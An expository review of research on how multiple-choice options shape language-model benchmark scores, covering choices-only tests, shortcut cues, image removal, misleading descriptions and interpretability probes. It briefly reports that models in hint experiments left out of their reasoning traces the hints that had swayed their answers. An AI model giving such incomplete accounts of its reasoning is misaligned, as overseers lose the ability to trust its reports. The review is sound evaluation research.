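Removing options usually lowers scores on knowledge tests, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that it raised scores on several safety tests. The paper's format experiment collected 4,400 answers from five models to questions from five benchmarks. Half of the answers came from a setup that combined the answers of three calls to the model.

Without options, scores on a benchmark of social bias were 4.8 points higher, so the models appeared less biased. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, scores were 19.6 points higher. Scores on MMLU, which Gringras included to measure ability, were 9.2 points lower. On a set of plain factual questions, the difference was 1.0 point and not statistically significant.

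A program extracted the chosen letter when options were given, and a language model judged the answer when they were not. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to measurement and does not claim that removing options makes a model safer. The factual questions provide some evidence against a generally lenient judge, which should have raised those scores too. But the judge could still have been lenient only about flattery. A free answer can politely acknowledge the user's opinion and then discuss both sides, which a judge may accept, while a model with options has to agree or disagree. The hedged answers in the clinical study may have benefited in the same way.

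The effect also seems to depend on the model. One condition in Gringras's main experiment split each question into smaller tasks, handled them in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call. The separate calls usually didn't include the options, but the final call did. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower in this condition than when it answered directly, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. This is only indirect evidence about options, because splitting a question changes much more than its format, but it suggests that an average gap of 19.6 points is a poor guide to any particular model.

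### Do the rankings change?

If models used the options only to guess blindly when stuck, every model's score would rise but the ranking would stay the same, apart from luck. The ranking did stay the same in the news study, whichever model did the grading. On the atmospheric problems, there was one clear swap among the six models. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with options and about 7 points lower when both had to compute their answers.

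Other studies found larger changes. On LongAudioSpan, Gemini 3 Flash had the fourth-highest multiple-choice score but the highest open-ended score. This is partly because the open-ended grading gives credit for accurate timestamps, which Gemini 3 Flash handled better than the other models on the longest recordings. On HiToM, the order of DeepSeek-R1 and the two modes of Qwen3-8B changed completely, with Qwen3-8B without reasoning coming first when options were given and last when they weren't.

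*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that rankings of vision-language models on multiple-choice questions correlate only weakly with their rankings on open-ended questions. But the multiple-choice rankings also changed with the layout of the options. Rosenthal and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions, using 48 layouts of the same options, with differences such as "A." or "(a)" before each option and commas or line breaks between them. On one set, a change of layout moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last to first. A difference between multiple-choice and open-ended rankings could therefore be due to how the options are laid out as much as to whether options are given.

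Their models could write only enough to name an option, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. The size of the gap between two models also matters. GPT-5.2-mini averaged 10 points more than GPT-5.2-nano on one set and beat it in all 48 layouts. On the same set, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models led by 3 points on average but lost in seven layouts. A 10-point lead would probably hold if the layout changed, but it might not hold if the options were removed, since DeepSeek-V4-flash's 8-point lead did not.

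### What a gap can reveal about strategy

The difference between two scores is a net figure. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions without options. Options rescue a share *r* of the questions it would have got wrong and spoil a share *l* of those it would have got right. Its accuracy with options is then

*A* = *s*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *s*)*r*.

If *s* is 0.5, and options rescue 30% of the questions missed without them and spoil 30% of those answered correctly, accuracy is 50% in both formats. The gap is zero even though the options changed the outcome of 30% of the questions. The clinical study likewise had a small net difference despite many changed outcomes.

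Ignoring the losses also makes options look less helpful than they are. Among the audio answers that were clearly right or wrong, models were right 44% of the time without options and 66% of the time with them. The paired answers show that models corrected 56% of their wrong answers when given options, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Estimating that share from the two overall figures, on the assumption that options never turn a right answer wrong, gives only 38%.

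Even the rescue rate is compatible with different strategies. A model could reach 56% by eliminating an average of just over two of the three distractors whenever it was stuck. It could also recognise the right answer on 41% of the failures and guess blindly on the rest. Back-solving or a second attempt at the question would also give 56% if it worked equally often. Paired scores cannot distinguish these strategies. The evidence for nearest-match selection in atmospheric science came from what the models wrote, and the evidence against it on the testimonial question came from comparing each free answer with the list of options.

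Repeated runs would make the paired design more informative. If a model answered every question several times in each format, researchers could estimate how often its answers change by chance and subtract that from both *r* and *l*. They could also check whether a model that fails without options gives the same wrong answer each time. Repeating the same answer would suggest a settled mistake that the options correct, while giving different answers would suggest guessing.

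## Tests that hide the question or the image

Paired comparisons measure the total effect of the options on a model's score. Choices-only tests hide the stem to measure how well a model can score from the options alone, which paired comparisons can't show. Without its stem, the taxi question is just the numbers 12, 15, 17 and 20, and a model should pick the right one about a quarter of the time.

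### Chance and other baselines

Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, but a program can sometimes do better without reading anything. If C is the correct answer to 31 of 100 questions, a program that always answers C will score 31%. Researchers call this the majority baseline.

Other baselines use the text of the options. Piercy and colleagues wrote several for their video benchmarks, including rules that pick the longest or the shortest option. Longest-option rules often work because test writers tend to add qualifications to the right answer so that nobody can dispute it. Another rule picks the odd one out, meaning the option with the lowest average similarity to the rest. The similarity of two options is the number of different words and two-word phrases they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. The opposite rule picks the option with the highest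 average similarity, since writers sometimes create wrong options by changing one detail of the right answer. When options tie, the rule gets the expected score of a random choice among them.

If researchers try five of these rules and report the best, it will usually beat chance slightly by luck, especially on a small benchmark.

### Above chance without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on three benchmarks, giving them the options without the stems. Each prompt began with a few solved examples in the same format. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, by up to 33 points.

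The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. Llama 2 scored 58.5% without the description. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style could reveal the answer.

The study tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the benchmarks. To check this, the researchers printed the correct answer under all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline. They also tried leaving the options blank or removing them. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. They probably had not memorised the letters, but they could have remembered the wording of a right answer without its letter, which none of these prompts would detect.

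Another explanation was that some options look right on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with ordinary accuracy, they treated the model as guessing among the options it accepted. If it accepted the key and one distractor, it scored 0.5. If it accepted only distractors, it scored 0, and if it rejected everything, it scored 0.25. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

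The last explanation was that models work out the missing question. When asked to guess the question and then answer it, they scored about as well as when they simply chose an option. But the two methods often led to different choices, so guessing the question was probably only one of several strategies. The researchers also examined 43 ARC questions where Llama 2 chose the correct option and its invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of these cases, the invented question meant the same as the original.

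### What reasoning models write without the question

The follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Every model answered with and without the stem, and with and without written reasoning. The prompt allowed "any strategy necessary".

All 12 models scored well above chance without the stem. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, about the score expected from answering 41% of the questions correctly and guessing at random among four options on the rest. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs with the stem, but in only 15 without it. Giving GPT-5 mini more time to reason lengthened its traces but raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

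One researcher read 180 ARC traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B and sorted them by the strategy the model used to choose its answer. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, and the two agreed on 93%.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Living things "need energy to survive", which is true whatever the question |
| Eliminating | Spiders don't eat grass, so that food chain is wrong |
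| Finding patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The stem probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

The models sometimes used shallow cues but more often used the other strategies, all of which require some of the knowledge or reasoning that the questions are meant to test. Traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer, as were the rare traces whose reasoning didn't support the final choice.

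When a model inferred a question and chose correctly, its question matched the hidden one in 83% of ARC cases and 77% of MMLU cases, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose wrongly. Working out the question could lead models to the answer, but they could also pick an option for some other reason and then write a question to fit it. A question written to fit the correct option would probably be closer to the original than one written to fit a wrong option. The study also can't rule out that memory contributed, although none of the inferred questions matched the original word for word.

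These traces may be more trustworthy than those in the hint experiments, where models often left out the hints that had influenced their answers. Here the prompt allowed any strategy, so models had little reason to present a shortcut as legitimate reasoning. The traces also mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time.

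In one case, the researchers changed the options to test a strategy directly. The hidden question was what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle, which was wrong. This change in answer is better evidence of the strategy than the trace alone, but it comes from only one question.

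### Clues that a trained classifier can find

A model that sees a benchmark's options for the first time may miss patterns that are obvious across thousands of questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half.

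| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| Super GPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% before training, so an ordinary choices-only prompt can underestimate how often the choices alone reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro added such distractors to MMLU, and the classifier scored slightly higher with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four.

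The MMMU-Pro result stands out because the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. But Chandak and colleagues combined the benchmark's standard and vision subsets, which present the same questions in two formats. If the random split put one copy of a question in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier could have memorised some answers. The 51% would then overstate how well the clues it learned work on new questions.

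These figures describe the benchmarks more than the models evaluated on them. The classifier learned what correct answers look like in one benchmark from many labeled examples, and a model under evaluation normally has no such training. Chandak and colleagues similarly note that a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, shows how hard such clues are to remove. Chandak and colleagues report that Turner and Kurzeja found that picking the odd one out, without seeing the question, gave high accuracy on the original multiple-choice version. In a made-up example, the options say that a coin dropped from a skyscraper will kill someone, crack someone's skull, go through the pavement, or do no serious harm. The first three describe the same myth, and only one option can be right, so the answer must be the last.

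*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains that they meant TruthfulQA for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another. The multiple-choice version originally scored each answer separately, so a model couldn't compare them until people began showing all the answers together.

A later official version gives each question one right and one wrong answer, which leaves no odd one out. The trained classifier scored 83% on this version. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used a much simpler statistical model, based on six surface features of an answer's wording. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this accuracy comes from the subject, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

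### Hazardous knowledge without the question

WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use it to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model or removed it, so they want low scores. But a model without this knowledge may still score above chance by using clues in the options.

Several studies have found such clues in the biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct 42% of the time. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are usually correct when they appear, and the small model gemma-2b-it tends to choose them whatever the other options are.

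The same study tried every order of the four options. With the stem, gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders. Without the stem, it still got 39 of these (23%) right in all 24 orders. A model with fixed but arbitrary preferences would favour the key about a quarter of the time, so chance could explain this result. However, the model got 72 of the 172 (42%) right without the stem in at least 20 of the 24 orders, which is harder to explain by chance.

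*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions from the options alone, twice the rate expected by chance. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result for Llama 3.3, one of the models tested, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public. A score of 40% or 50% on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept hazardous knowledge. The paper also provides a subset of 868 questions that excludes those the models could solve from the options alone.

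The evidence on the cybersecurity questions is thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined questions on which a model's accuracy recovered when researchers tried to undo the removal of knowledge. The longest option was correct on 52% of 21 such questions and 14% of seven others, though both samples are very small. One question is about what the "-max_len" flag does in a testing tool, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. A test-taker can guess this from the flag's name, but the name is in the stem, so a choices-only test could miss this shortcut.

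### Do models use these clues when they have the question?

A model that can answer correctly without the stem may still solve the question properly when given the stem.

However, the clues remain when the stem is restored, and a model that can't work out the answer would benefit from using them, as the eliminating model does in the simple model of the score.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different answers. The correct answer might be "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options can't distinguish the two questions, so it can't do better than chance.

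The pairs came from 7,611 existing questions on science and common sense. Two questions could form a pair if each one's correct answer was close in meaning to one of the other's distractors, so that both answers were plausible for both questions. A program then chose the largest possible set of pairs that used no question twice, which produced 820 questions. Three doctoral students compared 50 of these with randomly paired questions and found the distractors in the 50 significantly more plausible.

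Twelve models answered both the original questions and the contrast set, with the stems included. Any model that owed its rank to clues in the options should have ranked lower on the contrast set, but the rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt (four of the 66 pairs of models changed order) and 0.91 with ten (three pairs). Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater".

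This is good evidence that clues did not decide the ranking, but weaker evidence that models ignored them. Suppose every model answers a share *p* of the questions from the options alone and gets a share *s* of the rest right by reading the stem. Its accuracy on the contrast set is then

*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*s*.

If *p* is the same for all models, the ranking depends only on *s*, whether *p* is zero or 30%. The test can therefore detect a model that relies on the options more than others do, but not a reliance that all models share equally. A better measure would be how often a model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. A model that reads the stems correctly never does this, while a model that relies only on the options always does, as long as the options stay in the same order.

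The models were also early ones, from the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families, so the result may not hold for reasoning models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* did not repeat the contrast set on its newer models, but it did test models on Super GPQA with and without the stem. When they answered without written reasoning, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the stem as with it, so much of their ordinary score could have come from the options. The stem made a clearly larger difference when they used reasoning.

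In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) separated harmful shortcuts from reasonable inferences in up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose an answer from the options alone and then guessed the question. If they chose correctly but guessed the wrong question, the item counted as having a shortcut.

One set of options included Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other items are hard to dispose of, and answer the inferred question.

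The models solved 83% of TruthfulQA's questions without the stem, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts. The 6% figure may be too low, because the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. A model that remembered a question from its options would guess it correctly, and the audit would count the guess as a reasonable inference. The automatic judge was also fallible, agreeing with human annotators on 82% of items.

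If models relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the flagged questions when they also had the stem. Across ten models, average accuracy was 77% on both flagged and unflagged questions. On TruthfulQA, it was 60% on flagged questions and 78% on the others. Super GPQA was an exception, with 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the others. It was also the hardest of the 12 benchmarks for these models, which fits the idea that models use shortcuts when they cannot otherwise answer a question. But the flagged questions may have been easier for some other reason.

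The ranking of the ten models did not change when the researchers left out the flagged questions. The unchanged ranking adds little information, because each model's score moved by less than one point.

### Questions without their images

A similar test for vision-language benchmarks gives the model the stem and options without the picture. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran it in *MMGist* on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times. Without the images, their average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about school science diagrams. Overall, 40.7% of the questions counted as solvable without the image. For most question types, this meant the models were right more than half the time, but for yes/no questions the threshold was 80%.

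How much the image helps depends heavily on the benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions from ten subject areas, with and without the images. The image raised accuracy by 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions. A small gain can mean either that the text is enough on its own or that the models cannot get anything useful from the image.

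Some models won't answer a question when its image is missing, which complicates the comparison. In the same study, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images, and the researchers excluded such cases. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave a plain grey image to models that can't run without one. If a study counts refusals as errors, it will underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone.

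Carefully chosen distractors can bring a model's score without the image down to chance. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built from CT and MRI scans. For questions about disease, every distractor was either another disease of the same body part or "no pathology seen", so a model couldn't eliminate options by matching a disease to an organ. Without the scans, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to about 25%. The same models stayed noticeably above chance on the medical questions in MMMU when the images were removed.

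These results show that a high score on MMMU or AI2D is weak evidence of visual skill, though, as with the choices-only test, they don't establish that models ignore the picture when they have it. The MMMU result may also help explain why Claude so often began with the options on that benchmark. If the text and some background knowledge are enough to judge the options, a model has less need to work from the picture.

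### What comes from the options, the stem and general knowledge

A score of 51.2% without the image doesn't show how much the options helped. A stem might describe a patient's symptoms so fully that a doctor could name the disease without the scan or the options. Yuan and colleagues identify two causes of success without the image: general knowledge and wording that makes only one answer plausible. But the second cause includes wording in both the stem and the options, so further tests are needed to separate their effects.

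| What the model gets | Possible sources of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Options only | Clues in the options, and general knowledge about them |
| Stem and options | The above, plus clues and facts in the stem |
| Stem only, with a free answer | Clues and facts in the stem, and general knowledge |
| Image and options | A match between the picture and one option |

The 51% on MMMU-Pro and the 51.2% on MMMU are similar only by coincidence. The first figure belongs in the first row because it comes from a classifier trained on ten-option questions, and the other belongs in the second row because it comes from models answering without any special training.

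Models' low scores on open-ended questions without the image suggest that stems alone often reveal little. In Butsanets and colleagues' study, models correctly answered 2% to 10% of the open-ended questions about scans without seeing the scan. They scored 11.5% to 33% on two older medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, so those stems do give away some answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of its basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

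In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) removed the image and the stem one at a time. They wrote 2,366 questions about pictures related to Polish language and culture. To get a multiple-choice question right, a model had to choose the correct answer in every rotation of the options. With four options, random guessing would succeed only (1/4)⁴ = 0.4% of the time, so the scores below can't be compared with the usual 25% chance rate.

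| Model | Everything | Image and options, no stem | Stem and options, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 65.9% | 56.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 64.1% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 47.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 53.0% | 4.4% |

Removing the stem lowered these models' scores by only 8 to 15 points. Kołos and colleagues suggest that one option often fits the picture better than the others. If a photograph shows a particular castle and the options are four castles, a model has little need to read the question. The options alone don't give away the answer, because the model still has to recognise the castle. But the benchmark tests understanding of the question less than its design suggests.

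Removing the image lowered scores far more, though the three other models still scored about 24% to 29%, at least about 60 times the rate expected by chance. Claude's 4.4% may reflect refusals to answer without a picture. On open-ended questions, the same four models got between 1% and 12% right without the image. The difference suggests that the options helped, but it can't show reliably how much, because the open-ended questions were different and required exact Polish spelling.

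A cleaner study would test the same questions under the conditions in all four rows of the table, using the same models and repeated runs. The gap between the second and third rows, corrected for guessing, would then show how much the options help when there is no picture.

### Text that favours one wrong option

Besides hiding part of a question to see what a model can do without it, researchers can keep everything and add misleading text to see what changes the model's choice. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested six open vision-language models this way on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The model saw the picture or video, the stem, the options and a short description that might be wrong, and the prompt warned it of this.

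In one example, boys are building sandcastles on a beach. The stem asks what they are doing, and the options are building castles, tunnelling, fighting and eating. The misleading description says that two boys are wrestling and shoving each other, which clearly supports "fighting" without using the word. Le and colleagues call this option-redirecting text. They compared it with a faithful description and with contradictory text, which was false and relevant to the question but didn't support any particular option.

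These are the average accuracies of the six models:

| Benchmark | No description | Faithful | Contradictory | Option-redirecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 84% | 97% | 84% | 45% |
| A-OKVQA | 85% | 92% | 85% | 64% |
| VCR | 68% | 82% | 68% | 48% |
| Causal-VidQA | 71% | 78% | 71% | 61% |

False text lowered accuracy by 10 to 39 points when it supported an option and made almost no difference when it supported none. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. On ScienceQA, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models lost 44 points and the smaller one lost 24.

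Length probably accounts for part of this contrast, since a longer false description may be more convincing. Le and colleagues matched the redirecting text in length to the faithful descriptions, but the contradictory text was shorter. On ScienceQA, the redirecting text averaged 53 tokens and the contradictory text 6. The averages were 14 and 10 on Causal-VidQA, where the redirecting text did the least damage.

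Answer-first models could also have produced these results. Such a model, if it trusted the description, would conclude that the boys were fighting and then find "fighting" in the list. If a false description suggested something absent from the list, such as flying a kite, the same model would find no match and might look at the picture again. It would then avoid the error, just as the absence of 14 from the options prevented one in the taxi question. The models replied with only a letter, so their responses don't show which route they took. A further test could keep the redirecting description but remove "fighting" from the options. If the model then returned to the right answer, the false text had misled it only because the list contained a match.

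## What models' internal states show

In many of the experiments so far, the model replied with a single letter, which doesn't show how it chose. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes to produce that letter.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In most current models, a token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When such a model reads the taxi question, its activations at the end of the stem can't depend on the options. Its activations at the end of the first option, 12, can depend on the stem and on 12, but not on 15, 17 or 20.

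### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They might collect the activations at the end of each option in many questions, train the probe to tell right options from wrong ones, and test it on new questions. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about which option is right, but the model may not use that information.

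Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations to choose an answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let that second run finish. Suppose the right answer is A in one prompt and B in the other. If copying activations from the B run into the A run makes the model answer B, those activations affect the answer.

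### Finding the option and naming its letter

A model that answers with one letter has to find the right option and then link it to its label, a skill called symbol binding. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues showed that a model can have some of the knowledge without this skill. They tested Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when they scored it on the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with text.

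The researchers then looked for the parts of the larger model that produce the letter. Most of these were attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and make the model more likely to write that letter. They rely on "content gatherer" heads, which bring information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. Of the model's 5,200 heads and other main components, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. This explanation of the letter heads held only partly when random letters replaced A to D. The researchers did not study how the model determines which option is right.

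Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tracked the answer letter across layers in three smaller models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the last token's activations at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, mainly because of a single attention head. To find when the letter emerged, they applied the model's output step to earlier layers, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The right letter gained most at layers 26 and 29. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first favoured A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

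Both studies focused on the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed a choice the model made while it was still processing the options.

### From option scores to a letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examines earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It uses 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions that only require copying a colour, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

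A probe trained on ARC-Easy could predict whether an option was right from the activations at the line break after it. The probe did poorly in the early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate through the last. Without retraining, it also picked the right option on every colour question from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. The models also seemed to keep track of earlier options. On the colour questions, the activations at the label C differed depending on whether option B had been right.

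Wong and colleagues then trained a probe to identify the winner among all four options. In the middle layers, the probe could do this at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer prompt, it could identify the winner only in late layers.

This result doesn't show whether the probe detected the option's position or its label, because the second option is normally also option B. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels and left the texts in place. In the taxi question, the options might become C for 12, A for 15, D for 17 and B for 20. The right answer is still second in the list, but its label is now A. After the last option, the probe could still identify the winning option's position but not its label. Close to the answer, the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues conclude that models first select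 a winning option and then attach the label.

Wong and colleagues' patching experiments support part of this account. Suppose "white" is the right answer and is labelled A in one prompt and B in another. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's answer moved towards A, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way). They copied either all the activations at the ends of the two options involved or only the correctness score, the one component that the first probe reads. They matched the options between runs either by label or by text.

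| Copied activations | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness score, matched by label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Correctness score, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Everything, matched by label | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Everything, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The contrast between the first two rows has a simpler explanation than that of Wong and colleagues, who take it as a sign that the correctness score is tied to the label. "White" is right in both prompts, so copying its score from one to the other should change very little. Matching by label gives a wrong option the score of the right one, and the model then moves towards the wrong option. On this reading, the first row is good evidence that the models use the scores, but weak evidence that the scores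 are tied to labels.

The last row suggests that labels are available early. When only the labels differ between the prompts, copying everything at the end of "white" also copies information about its old label, and the model's answer shifts most or all of the way back to that label. So the model may link labels to texts before the late stage, then use that stage to retrieve the winning option's label.

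The evidence for an early decision is weaker. Wong and colleagues found that copying the components that the winner probe reads had almost no effect after the last option or at the word "Answer", and a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the letter. The probe can read the winner's position early, but the model may not use it in that form. The model could instead retrieve the four scores when it has to answer and select the highest.

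The two models tested were also small, and they answered easy questions without written reasoning. Models that can answer ARC-Easy questions outright would gain little from eliminating options, so the two-stage account may apply only to questions of that kind.

### Answers that don't reach the output

If a model can identify the right option but still gives the wrong letter, its score understates its ability. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such answers from single attention heads. A head weights earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each of them. The researchers compared the query at the end of the prompt with the key at the line break after each option, and took the option with the best match as the head's answer.

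The attention head was chosen on 5% of each dataset and tested on the rest. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 64.0% on HellaSwag, but only from 59.1% to 62.5% on MMLU. The instruction-tuned version gained only 3.1 points on HellaSwag, which suggests that much of the base model's difficulty was probably with the format. Removing all heads of this kind reduced accuracy to near chance, which shows that the model depends on them.

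The largest gains probably overstate the models' hidden knowledge. Every question included two options that were never right, "None of the above" and "I don't know". On a set of dialogue questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.9%, while its best attention head scored 68.7%. Guessing among the other four options would score about 25%, so the model may often have picked one of these two. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the head using questions with known answers, which would favour heads that ignore both options.

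Vision-language models also depend on this last step. Rosenthal and colleagues compared different sets of labels for the same options and measured how decisively certain copying heads attended to the labels. Accuracy was higher with label sets that drew more decisive attention, with a correlation of about 0.93 on both datasets.

### Elimination or matching?

A score for each option is consistent with both strategies, so the probe can't distinguish them. A model using an option-first strategy might read "12", work out that 12 miles would cost $43, and give the option a low score. A model using an answer-first strategy might reach 15 by the end of the stem, then score each option by how well it matches 15. In both cases, 15 gets a high score and the other options get low ones.

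The model processes tokens in order, so its score at the end of the first option can't come from comparing that option with the others. Wong and colleagues report one accuracy figure for all four positions. Splitting it by position would show how much the later scores gain from the options before them. Separating out the questions that the model gets wrong in the open-ended format would also help. If the scores still favour the right option on those questions, the model must have recognised or tested it instead of matching it to a correct answer of its own.

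*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence against matching. Ok and Lee tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came at the start of the prompt and 54.5% when it came after the options, which is about the same as with no passage. In that second order, the options' activations can't reflect the passage. Replacing them with activations from the passage-first run raised accuracy to 60.5%, making up about 40% of the difference. Models that answer immediately therefore seem to do much of their evaluation of the options while reading them.

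In another experiment, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options' tokens from attending to it directly. The options' tokens could still attend to the question's tokens, which could attend to the passage. Accuracy fell to 42.5%. If the models had already formed an answer by the end of the question, they could have matched the options against it there, and accuracy should have held up fairly well.

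The 42.5% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is well below the 54.5% that the models scored when the options came before the passage. Blocking the connection must have done some damage beyond hiding the passage. Some reading questions, such as those that ask which statement is true, also have no definite answer until the options appear. Still, the result is hard to explain if models usually finish solving the question before they read the options.

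Options may also affect one another in later layers. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured how strongly the activations of different parts of a prompt vary together, using 14 models and 12 benchmarks. In the middle layers, a few shared patterns dominated the whole prompt. In the late layers, distinct relationships appeared among the options and between the options and the question, a sequence Eliasof calls "compress-then-compare". The compression also occurs when models write open-ended answers, so it is not specific to choosing among options. Activations can also vary together without the model comparing the options. A patching test gives more direct evidence that the options' activations affect the answer. Eliasof replaced one option with another text of the same length and copied only the replacement's activations into the original run. The replacement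 became the model's top choice in about one example in ten.

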